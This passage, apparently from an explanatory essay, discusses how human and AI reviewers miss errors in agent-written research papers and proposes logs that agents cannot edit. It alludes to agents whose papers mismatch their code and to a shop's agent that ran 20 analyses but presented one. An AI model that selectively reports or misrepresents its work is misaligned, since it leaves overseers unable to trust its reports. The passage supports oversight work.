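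Human reviewers also miss errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers, and more than half of the mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the planted errors, so it is unclear whether people would have caught more than the models did. Controlled evidence on how often people miss errors in agent-written papers still seems to be lacking.

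Better records would help both kinds of reviewer. The grader in *Into the Unknown* found the mismatches because it could compare each paper with its code and logs, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found three further kinds of failure when reviewers could see the agents' working files. The shop's developers could have software record every analysis the agent runs, in a log that the agent can't edit. They would still have to judge whether the analysis of delivery prices was sound, but they would know that it was one of 20 that the agent had run.
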